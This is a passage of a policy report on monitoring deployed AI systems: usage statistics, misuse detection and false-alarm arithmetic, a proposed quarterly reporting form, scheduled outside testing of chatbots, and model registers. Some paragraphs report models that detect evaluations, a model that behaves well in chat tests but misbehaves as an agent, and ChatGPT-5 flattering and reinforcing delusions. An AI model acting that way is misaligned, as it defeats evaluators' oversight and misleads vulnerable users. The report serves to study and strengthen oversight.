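For a topic that accounts for 1% of conversations, a sample of a million conversations gives a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. But if one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, the sample will contain about ten, probably too few to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. For this purpose, it switches off the size threshold and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. In one such run, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a spam network. Because Clio can produce either anonymous statistics or leads on particular customers, a law that requires developers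 to report the statistics should state that it does not require them to hand over the leads.

### What the usage reports contain

The Anthropic Economic Index applies this kind of analysis to work. One edition analyzed one million conversations from February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier. In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with a small daily sample. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

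The figures on autonomy would probably interest a regulator more. A classifier rates from 1 to 5 how much of the decision-making the user leaves to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. If that pattern spread to tasks with higher stakes, people would check the work less often along the way.

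Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users, a tenth of whom thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year. The respondents do not represent the workforce, since about 30% work in computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. A November study of scientific use covered 207,049 sessions, 33.7% of which involved data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

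OpenAI's equivalent, Signals, sorts ChatGPT messages into asking, doing and expressing, ranks countries by messages per person, and lets anyone download the data. By the time it covered messages from September 2026, the page was only weeks behind events. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* gives complete estimates for 111 countries of how much use comes from people aged 35 and over. A separate series, Enterprise Signals, tracks adoption by industry and business function. In 2025, more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, so a government that looked only at workplaces would miss most consumer use.

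### Misuse reports

Developers report misuse as totals and as case studies. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). This sixteenfold rise in bans does not show an equal rise in misuse. Better detection or more users could account for some of it, and the newer page lists more grounds for a ban, including use from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer the service.

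Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed the ban in 42,000 cases (about 11%). The reversals don't show how many bans were mistaken, since about 96% of the banned accounts never appealed. Many of those accounts may have been automated, with no legitimate owner to appeal, and some may have belonged to real users who left instead of appealing.

The case studies are much more detailed, but they are deliberately selected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. It states that the cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles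 in real news outlets under the names of invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in either operation. Such a report helps an editor who receives a pitch from one of those journalists, but an agency cannot use it to judge whether influence operations are becoming more common.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for how much the model had helped and how much harm might result. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the sample could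 have shifted toward more serious cases if investigators wrote those up more fully. The rise is concerning, but it is weak evidence about attackers as a whole.

### Why most alarms are false

Developers find much of this misuse with automated detectors, which score conversations and flag those with high scores. Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. For example, if 10,000 out of one billion conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 9,900 harmful conversations and about one million harmless ones.

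| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 998,990,010 | 999,990,000 |
| Total | 1,009,890 | 998,990,110 | 1,000,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

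share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Because misuse is very rare here, the false alarm rate (f) matters far more than the detection rate (s). Raising s from 99% to 100% would add only 100 true alarms. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut f a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

A second detector can help a lot. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, running it on the flagged conversations would leave 9,801 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, because they tend to make mistakes on the same material. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's detectors often wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary questions about computer security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The detectors also missed some misuse, flagging only 31% of a group of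 conversations about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, although some of the rest may have been within the rules.

People have to review the alarms that remain. Reviewing a million alarms at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working full time for a year. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its investigators combine alarms with tips from partners and public sources before deciding what an account was doing and who was behind it.

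Governments should therefore ask for more than the number of alarms. In the example, if harmful conversations doubled to 20,000, the number of alarms would rise by less than 1%, and nobody would notice. The number would rise by about 10%, with no change in harm, if a software update raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. An agency needs to know how many conversations the developer searched, how many alarms people reviewed and how many cases they confirmed. It also needs an estimate of how many harmful conversations the detector misses. To produce one, developers would have to plant test conversations and count how many the detector catches, because only about one in ten million unflagged conversations is harmful, too few to measure by checking a random sample.

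The arithmetic is an even stronger reason not to require developers to forward every alarm to the police. In the example, the police would receive about a million harmless conversations along with 9,900 harmful ones.

Some detectors are precise enough for developers to routinely refer what they flag. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Fingerprint matching should be wrong far less often than a model's judgment of what someone meant, but it detects only material that somebody has already identified.

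### A one-page quarterly return

Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could start requesting, along with the drawbacks of each. Inference volume, the amount of text that models process for users, would measure growth, though it is coarse and a survey might work just as well. Volume by sector, using the standard industry codes that statistical offices already assign to companies, could show whether hospitals or banks depend heavily on one model. Volume by region could be compared with local employment. Intended use, such as therapy or screening CVs, would help regulators decide where to look first. The degree of tool use, such as how often a model can browse the web, gives a rough idea of how far it can act on its own.

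A government could turn that list into a one-page form. The version below adds the lessons from the base-rate calculation and the testing incidents.

| Line | What the firm reports | Who files it | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Volume | Tokens processed and active accounts, by model | Host | Which models are large enough to justify closer oversight |
| 2. Sector | Share of tokens by industry code | Host | Whether a financial or health regulator should require a backup plan for losing a model |
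| 3. Region | Share of tokens by region | Host | Where to study effects on jobs or pay for training |
| 4. Intended use | Share of sampled conversations in about 20 fixed categories | Application provider | Which uses to test or inspect first |
| 5. Tool use | Share of sessions in which the model could browse, run code or spend money, and the median number of actions per human prompt | Application provider | Whether rules written for chatbots need provisions for agents |
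| 6. Misuse | Conversations searched, alarms, alarms reviewed and cases confirmed, by type of harm, plus bans and successful appeals | Whoever runs the detector | Where to send investigators, and whose detectors need an outside test |
| 7. Internal runs | Test and training runs with possible internet access, how many the developer searched for unauthorized actions, and how many it found | Developer | Whether a developer is looking hard enough for incidents |

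Only line 7 covers models before release. Developers could submit it with the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk that state law already requires. If a developer reported 100,000 runs and had searched none of them, people would ask why. Anthropic might have faced that question months before the review of July 2026.

The form leaves out one measure that Stein and colleagues suggest, the number of minutes a host's service is down each month. They acknowledge that hosts already have commercial reasons to limit downtime, and a regulator worried about how outages affect hospitals could learn more from the hospitals.

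Most of this takes little work. Hosts already have the token counts, and a Clio-style run on a million conversations would supply line 4. Line 6 would take the most work because people have to review the alarms, though a developer could estimate the number of true alarms from a random sample. Lines 5 and 7 require developers to agree on what counts as an action or a run, and the first few returns would probably have poor data on both.

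### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is a serious one for Clio itself. Its protections are statistical, and Tamkin and colleagues admit that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to written summaries. They also mention that a summary could expose a small community without naming anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* examines the harder case of a deliberate attack.

A quarterly return would be safer because the government would receive only counts in fixed categories, never conversations or summaries of them. Counts suit differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular person's data contributed to a total. Figures that come from only a few customers could still reveal an individual customer's usage. If a rural region has one hospital, for example, the region's health-care token count is that hospital's count, so the form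 should require firms to merge such figures with others. OpenAI already applies privacy thresholds before it publishes data on areas such as US states.

Those precautions won't satisfy people who object to a machine reading their conversations at all. Most developers already scan for misuse, and the return would not require them to keep any data longer. But it would give them an official reason to continue scanning, and a later government could add more intrusive lines to the form. The legislature could guard against such additions by listing the permitted lines in the statute.

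One objection is that figures by sector or region would reveal trade secrets by showing competitors where to find customers. Statistical offices routinely deal with this problem. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest this arrangement as a model for AI. The office could collect each firm's figures in confidence and publish only combined totals.

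This works less well when there are very few firms. If two hosts dominate a sector, each can subtract its own tokens from the total and learn the other's. To prevent this, the office could publish growth rates instead of amounts, round the figures, or wait a year before publishing. Firms also need less secrecy than it may appear, since OpenAI voluntarily publishes business adoption by industry. Volume seems more sensitive, and OpenAI's public map ranks countries by messages per person without giving the numbers.

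Too much confidentiality is also risky. Stein and colleagues warn that when other industries were allowed to keep this kind of data completely secret, commercial interests conflicted with public safety. The volume lines could go to a statistical office that keeps each firm's figures secret, and line 6 to an agency that can act on it.

### Selective figures and mismatched categories

When reporting is voluntary, companies choose what to publish and when. Anthropic published three editions of its Economic Index in the first half of 2026, but in mid-November the index's page was still dated 26 June. The June edition also changed the sampling and added a classifier, which makes it harder to compare with earlier editions. There may be good reasons for these choices, but a fixed form would be more useful to an agency because every firm would answer the same questions on the same date, even when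 the answer is zero. A firm that changed its method could report one quarter using both the old and new methods to keep the series comparable.

Requiring firms to report misuse figures could backfire, because a firm that searches less thoroughly will find less misuse. It helps to report the number of conversations searched and to test the detector with planted examples of misuse, which shows whether a low count reflects good behavior or a weak detector. An outsider should choose the test conversations, or the firm could tune its detector to catch them.

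Even honest firms sort conversations differently. When a doctoral student asks for help with a thesis chapter, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft data, counts this as "market work". Anthropic separates work, coursework and personal use, and finds that theses are typical of coursework. The classifier in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) offers only work or non-work, and the student's request could fall into either. Anthropic's figure of 35% to 50% for personal use therefore can't be compared with the 70% of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work. The units also differ, because Anthropic counted conversations rather than messages.

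Some categories are also much easier to apply than others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its classifiers against human labels using kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The classifier for purpose (work, coursework or personal use) scored 0.82 on 194 conversations. The classifier for the user's intent scored only 0.55, and its "expressing" label was correct 35% of the time. Quarterly reports should therefore ask for purpose but not intent.

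A government can impose common categories. The EU's Digital Services Act already does so for content moderation, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) came with completed copies of the EU's standard templates. For AI use, the agency could also send every firm the same few thousand labeled conversations, all invented or donated, and have each firm report how its classifier performed. The agency could then correct the returns:

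true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

If a firm reports that 30% of its conversations concern work, and its classifier catches 90% of work conversations but mislabels 10% of the others as work, the true share is 25%. This correction is reliable only for common uses. For something as rare as the harmful conversations in the earlier example, a small mistake in the false-positive rate would produce an error larger than the share being estimated.

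Fixed categories also become outdated. Guru and colleagues sorted hackers' behavior using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, and found a place for every action they observed. But the catalog had no entry for letting an AI agent run the whole operation, which was what set the most dangerous attackers apart. A free-text box for new patterns would be a sensible addition to the form, and the agency could revise the categories once a year.

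### Business customers

Most published research on usage is about consumers. The original Clio study excluded business accounts and all traffic from the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. The 2026 index includes API traffic, but only what passes directly through Anthropic. In the insurance example, the claims handler's requests go through Amazon, so they would not appear in Anthropic's figures. Yet regulators have the most reason to ask about decisions on insurance claims, loans and job applications.

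This is why the return asks hosts for token counts and application providers for the purpose of their products. Only the company whose servers ran the model should report volume, so that the same tokens aren't counted twice. Small software firms could be exempt, or could state their product's purpose once, when they sign up with a host, which would then file line 4 for them. Customers who allow no storage of their text would still be included in the token counts, but nobody could check their stated purpose.

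When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no hosting provider to report how the model is used. The only practical way to find out is to ask the company, as the US Census Bureau's business survey does, but the company may not know which employees have installed which models.

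## Outside testing of live models and reports from users

Firms supply every figure in their own quarterly returns, but outsiders can check a released product by repeatedly sending it the same questions or by collecting reports from people who have seen it go wrong. There are many faults to find. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

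Scheduled testing covers only models the tester can access, which usually excludes unreleased ones. Reports from outsiders can occasionally cover models that testers can't access, as in the Hugging Face and German wiki cases.

### How a scheduled test works

1. The tester writes questions with checkable answers and decides in advance what counts as a failure.
2. It asks all the questions twice in quick succession. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. The model has not changed between the two runs, so any difference between them is noise.
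3. It repeats the questions on a schedule, each in a fresh conversation, and records the date, product, settings and full answer.
4. Graders score the answers without knowing which round they came from.
5. The tester compares each topic's failure rate with the first round and investigates any difference larger than the noise.

The null test matters because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In a 2023 study that Kaplan cites, unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave answers that conflicted with their earlier ones 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively.

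Kaplan also gives a reason to score topics separately. He trained two small open-weight models on harmful medical advice, which made them more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. An overall score across all his questions would have missed the change. One of the models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the share of harmful training examples grew, but with reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful. Testers should therefore try both settings wherever a product offers them.

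### How many questions are enough

Suppose a chatbot fails 2% of the questions in the first round, and the tester wants to notice if the rate rises to 4%. The number of questions needed in each round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. For 2% and 4%, the answer is about 1,140 questions.

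| Failure rates to tell apart | Questions per round, 5% false alarms | Questions per round, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 33% | 46 | 100 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 2,480 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 8,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 | 25,500 |

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a permanent monitor. Someone who tested seven chatbots every week would make 364 comparisons a year and could expect about 18 false alarms even if no chatbot changed. A 0.1% rate would reduce that to about one every three years but require roughly twice as many questions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses statistics that accumulate evidence across rounds, so the tester can check as often as they like.

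The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so asking the same question in different words adds little. Kaplan asks most of his questions in six wordings but counts each set of six as one question. But a tester who repeats the same questions can compare the answers one by one, which can make the test several times more powerful.

Running the questions is cheap. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They spent about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Their requests to OpenAI cost about 0.7 cents each, so asking one model 1,140 questions a week at that price would cost about $400 a year. They cut answers off after 128 tokens, and longer answers would cost more. Grading would cost more than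 running the questions if people did it. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 38 hours to grade 1,140 answers.

### The chatbot voting test of October 2026

Before the November midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions voters ask. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When a tester asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

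Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the developer interface (the API). The nonprofit said a separate internal study had found Claude's answers through the API and the website comparable. By the formula above, about 50 questions through each route would probably have been enough to detect a drop from 33% to 10%, so the nonprofit should be able to settle the dispute easily by publishing that study. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

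NPR also ran a small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, and a test that stopped there would have recorded only refusals. When the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates to match the voter's politics.

Other election tests of the past year produced very different error rates. In May 2026, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February. These figures can't show whether chatbots improved or got worse between winter and autumn, because each group asked different products different questions.

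States United had also tested both products the previous autumn and found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. The fall to zero is encouraging, but the first round covered six states and the second only three of them. Zero errors in 402 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. Accurate answers could still be incomplete, and ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

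### Changes that outsiders have caught

During States United's second round of testing, Google's product changed in a way that a single test in January would have missed. From about 2 February, it often answered election questions with only a list of links instead of a written summary. Before the change, 55.6% of its summaries had mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the link-only answers did.

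Some changes are harder to see because the product keeps the same name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports tests of a model version supposedly frozen by its provider, using the same kind of questions in June and again in August. One component of the measured bias halved, while a closely related one did not change. Evidently, a frozen version can still behave differently if the software that serves it changes.

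Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger shift in how ChatGPT-5 responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In October 2025, they reran 14 conversations that another project, SpiralBench, had run in August through the same API model name. In August, harmful behaviors such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones about tenfold. In October, helpful behaviors outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin. The two teams may have set up their tests slightly differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because the older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times.

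A cheaper test can detect that something has changed, but not what. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some hosts report the highest of these. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts serve models. They looked for shifts in the probabilities of the reply's first token that were larger than the usual fluctuations. They found 36 likely changes among the 147 endpoints of six hosts, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year of tracking. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 or more for methods that analyze the text of the answers.

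Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned these probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore describes a method that needs only the text. It searches for prompts on which the model's top two choices for the first token are almost tied. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, and one choice then disappears from the replies. A testing body could run checks like these constantly and repeat its full set of questions whenever one detected a change.

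Some apparent changes in a model may come from the test itself. Cen and colleagues saw abrupt shifts on three dates in 2024. An OpenAI update explained the one on 2 October, but the one on 3 September, which appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, remains unexplained. Rival companies could have reacted to the same news, or the researchers' own software could have caused the shift. To tell these apart, a tester could include an open-weight model running on its own machine. If that model's answers shifted too, the cause would be in the test.

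### The developer interface and the consumer product

Other companies had raised similar objections before Anthropic objected to the voting test. In early 2024, a group of election officials, journalists and academics tested five models through their APIs and judged more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reports that Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the public would not use the developer model, and that Google made a similar complaint.

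The companies have a point, though the difference does not always favor them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, so a tester who relied on it would have overestimated the consumer products. The gap varied widely, reaching 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model sides with the user in moral disputes. Adding the hidden instructions that each chatbot is thought to use hardly changed the accuracy gap.

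Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat product, where it referred troubled users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini each drew on different kinds of sources for product recommendations through the API than in their chat products. No standard correction could convert API results into results for the consumer product, so studying what voters see requires testing the product they use.

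Testing chatbots through their websites is slower and legally riskier. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies, so 1,140 questions would take about a day. They warn that terms of service may forbid automated use of a chat website, even for research. Cen and colleagues avoided consumer chatbots partly because of usage limits and because the chatbots adapted to earlier conversations. The researchers would have needed new accounts every day to get around this adaptation. A government agency could negotiate permission for its own testing, but independent researchers would need a law or a company promise that overrides such terms.

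### Recognized tests, leaked questions and changing graders

Models that detect a test can undermine scheduled testing too. Kaplan reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to detect that it was being evaluated. He checked his own results for this problem and could not rule it out, though the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others. The problem should matter less for voting questions, because a tester can ask about registration deadlines in the same words a voter would use. It is a bigger concern for invented scenarios about deception or seizing power, which few users bring up.

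Tests that use only chat questions can also miss bad behavior in agents. Kaplan describes an experiment in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misbehaving model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The tester reveals even secret questions to the company by putting them to its model. If the questions end up in training data, the model may learn those answers without improving at anything else. The tester could replace a fifth of the questions each round, as labor-force surveys do with households, and check whether the model does better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones. The tester must also update the answer key when an election office changes a deadline.

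Human graders' standards also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They looked only at pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, when most people voted, their preference for the stronger model in each pair stayed steady.

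A testing body can guard against this by mixing some answers from the first round into every later round. If graders now fail answers they used to pass, their standards have become stricter. Chen and colleagues showed that a similar correction works. Estimating the graders' drift from other unchanged models cut the apparent decline of each model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Flaw disclosure and protection for researchers

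A fixed set of test questions finds only the failures its writers anticipated. Independent researchers find others by probing, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued if their methods break a company's terms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed adapting the system that security researchers have used for decades to report software flaws. Researchers would follow agreed rules and file standard reports. Developers would run disclosure programs that cover more than security flaws, and would promise not to punish good-faith research. A shared center would pass reports on to every affected company, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

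These reports are easier to check than most complaints because they include the steps to reproduce the flaw. The developer or an independent tester can repeat the steps and count how often the model fails. The steps also make duplicates easier to spot when two reports describe the same trick in different words. A company's promise to protect researchers would cost almost nothing and could take effect within weeks, but the company could withdraw it after an embarrassing report. A law could make the protection permanent, though it would need to exclude people who call themselves researchers while stealing data.

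### Public incident databases

Public databases collect events that have already become public. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, usually with a link to a news article. Its editors decide whether the article describes harm or near harm from an AI system, and they count all reports of the same event as one incident. By 2025, the database had more than 1,000 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and group those that seem to describe the same event. The software can cover far more news than human editors could read, but it can mistakenly split one event into two or merge separate events.

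Both depend on press coverage, so their counts partly reflect what interests journalists. The false police tip of July 2026 could not have entered a news-based database until 9 October, when Anthropic and the police made it public. A chart of such entries would show almost no break-ins by AI agents in spring 2026 and many after July, because that was when companies began disclosing them. The case of the insurance claimant whose summary left out the decisive paragraph would never appear in such a database.

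Two databases together can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one lists 300 events, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains a fifth of the first one's events. If the two collected events independently, it would also contain about a fifth of all events, which makes the total

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two lists include 440 different events, so at least 560 would be missing from both. The true total would probably be higher, because famous cases tend to get into every database and make the overlap too large. This method would also miss events that never reach the press.

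### Reports from the public

From January 2027, members of the public will be able to report incidents to New York's new office, as they already can in California. But the narrow definition of a critical safety incident also applies to these reports, and it would not cover a voter receiving the wrong deadline.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for lesser harms. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) adds that a government can start small and expand the system later, without a large new agency. New York could follow this advice by giving lesser complaints a separate voluntary form, which would also make the few urgent reports easier to find.

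The form should ask for the product, the date and a copy of the conversation, with private details removed. Staff could then ask the product the same question 50 times. If the failure occurs in 5% of answers, they would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. Staff should treat reports as duplicates only if they come from the same person and describe the same conversation. If two patients report the same bad advice, deleting one report would hide how far the problem had spread.

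The number of complaints is a poor guide to whether a product is getting worse, because it also depends on how many people use the product and have heard of the form, and on what they expect. The Chatbot Arena votes suggest that complaints may increase even when a model has not changed. Complaints are more useful as a source of new test questions. If several voters report wrong deadlines in Michigan, a scheduled test can measure how often the model gets them wrong and whether it makes the same mistake for other states.

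Members of the public may also be the only witnesses when an open-weight model causes harm. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should collect reports from the whole supply chain and make filing them cheaper. They also point out that no standards yet exist for reporting or analyzing AI incidents. Without them, a hospital and a software firm may describe the same failure so differently that nobody connects their reports.

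## Registers, version records, logs and agent identifiers

If a hospital and a software firm both recorded which model version they were using and when, an analyst could connect their reports even if they described the failure differently. Somebody has to set up those records before anything goes wrong. An investigator may need a register to find the company, a version record to know which model was running, and logs to work out what the model did.

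### What a model register holds

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would file an entry before releasing a model to the public. The entry would describe the company, the model's size and general design, the computing power and data used in training, the security around the model, and whether the weights are open. It would also include test results, the model's functions and a summary of how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would not need a license, and they would already have most of the information required.

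McKernon and colleagues propose fines set as a percentage of turnover, but they rely more on customers to enforce registration. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that the models were registered, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell.

The proposal is less helpful for tracing incidents. Developers would review their entries only twice a year, and could group models into families and keep details only for the most capable ones. This reduces paperwork, but when new versions arrive every two or three months, a complaint might concern a version whose entry is out of date. The US database of medical devices, which McKernon and colleagues describe as a precedent, is better suited to tracing because it identifies each device by model and version. Registration before public release would also miss models that stay inside the company, including the research model behind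 most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The registers that exist now

China's register is already large. In total, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a national filing by 31 October 2026, and 955 applications that call a filed model had registered with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing new filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives February totals of 796 services and 481 applications, so the number of registered applications roughly doubled in eight months.

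The duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Applications already on the market should display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a user with a complaint can name both the app and the model. But of the more than 1,100 services already on the list, only one changed its filed details in September and October. Developers surely updated more than one model in those two months, so the register probably doesn't record ordinary updates.

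The European Union has provided for a database of high-risk AI systems and a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers must also register systems in high-risk fields that they consider harmless enough to be exempt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, shortened the entry for exempt systems but kept the duty to register them. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a page on its AI Act help site, requires the Commission to publish the list of models and keep it current, subject to trade secrets.

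New York's register lists companies rather than models. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must file a statement of its names, offices, major owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years or after a material change. The payments news site The Paypers reports that developers must register through a new state portal by 1 January 2027. A developer that doesn't register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

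The New York duty starts before release, because it applies to anyone who develops or deploys a frontier model in the state. Investigators will be able to use the list to find out whom to call, but not which models the company has. The office could perhaps require companies to name their models, since the statute lets it decide what information the form requires.

### One product name, many versions

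A developer can change a product without renaming it, for example by replacing the model's weights, editing the hidden instructions sent with every request, adjusting a safety filter, adding a tool or changing the software that runs the model. Outside tests can reveal such a change but often not its cause. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about model components among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

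A useful change notice would contain the following.

| Field | What the investigator does with it |
|---|---|
| Version number, and the number it replaces | Matches the notice to the version in a log or complaint |
| Start and end of the rollout, with the share of traffic moved each day | Works out which version a user probably had |
| Part changed: weights, instructions, filters, tools or serving software | Narrows the search for a cause |
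| Reason for the change, and test results before and after | Checks whether the developer saw the problem coming |
| Date until which the old version remains available for testing | Repeats the incident on both versions |

Dates alone are often too vague, because developers tend to move users to a new version gradually. Suppose 30% of requests were going to the new version when an incident occurred. Without other evidence, there is a 30% chance that the new version was responsible. If it fails ten times as often as the old one, the chance rises to

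(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 81%

But the investigator is usually trying to find out the failure rates. Attaching the version number to every answer and saving it in the log is much better, and takes almost no effort. The number should cover the whole set-up, since changing a filter can matter as much as changing the model.

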